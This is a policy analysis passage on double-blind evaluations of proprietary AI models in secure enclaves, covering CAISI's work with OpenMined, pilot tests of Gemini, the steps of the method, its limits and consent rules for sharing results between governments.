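Some disputes over onward sharing would not arise if a second government could check a model for itself without receiving a copy. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined, signed in March 2026, covers research on ways to do this. NIST says the aim is to measure AI systems rigorously when models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential, for reasons such as intellectual property and national security. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards, and NIST's examples of what to measure are effects on the workforce and productivity. The announcement mentions neither foreign governments nor testing before release, so treating the project as a way of sharing with allies would be speculation.

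However, one foreign government's institute has already used OpenMined's software. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's institute tested Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts about content harmful in Singapore's context. The nonprofit AVERI ran a similar test with unreleased questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Google could not see the prompts or the replies.

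As in the 2024 trial with GPT-2, the test runs in a secure enclave, which hides its contents even from the company operating the machine. The method works in this order:

1. One party rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no special view of what is inside.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software running on it. Each party checks the fingerprint against the one it expects before uploading anything.
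3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both with the code needed to run them.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. It may black out secret passages, provided that they use only functions from an approved list that can't send data out.
5. The test runs only after both have approved it, and the result goes to whichever party or parties they chose.

A second government could use this to confirm, without relying on the first institute's word, that an agreed test run on the model in the enclave produced a particular score. It could also ask further questions without showing them to the developer. If the parties release only the score, no transcripts need to cross a border. The parties would have to choose this limit because the hardware does not impose it. In AVERI's test, its staff decrypted and graded the model's replies.

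That government would find it harder to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers will get. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* treats protection against a developer swapping models as a possible future addition. The Google test also fell short of the full design. Google's engineers could not run Gemini using only open-source components, so the evaluator could not have all the code inspected or checked against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's services also signed and verified the software's fingerprint, so an evaluator had to trust Google more than the design intends.

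Model size is another limit. The Google test used a single graphics processor, and the largest models need many. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concluded in January that such methods need significant efficiency gains before they are viable for frontier models. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues add in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that when many processors work together, the timing of their messages could leak proprietary information about the system. A long hacking test would also need its whole mock network inside the sealed environment. Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could help with cyber evaluations, but they call this speculation.

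Google is more optimistic about the approach. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) recommends it for highly sensitive tests, including those by government bodies. Google sells the cloud service that the pilot used, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, a developer's willingness to test a proprietary model this way is better evidence than the 2024 trial, which used public material.

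None of this removes the need for the model owner's consent. In the early deployments that *Enabling External Scrutiny* reviews, the owner could approve or refuse every research question, and the paper suggests legislation for cases where owners refuse important research. A developer that has agreed to its home government's request to hold everything can decline to upload the model. The human steps also remain the slowest part of the process. In the 2024 trial, agreeing on and running one tiny test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and just over one minute of that was computing time. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

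Double-blind testing also affects the choice of consent rule, because a developer that can't see the prompts or replies can't review a transcript before the second government passes it on. The developer would have to settle in advance which kinds of result may leave the enclave and who may have them. The agreement should also require the second government to report serious weaknesses so that the developer can fix them, even if the questions that exposed them stay secret.
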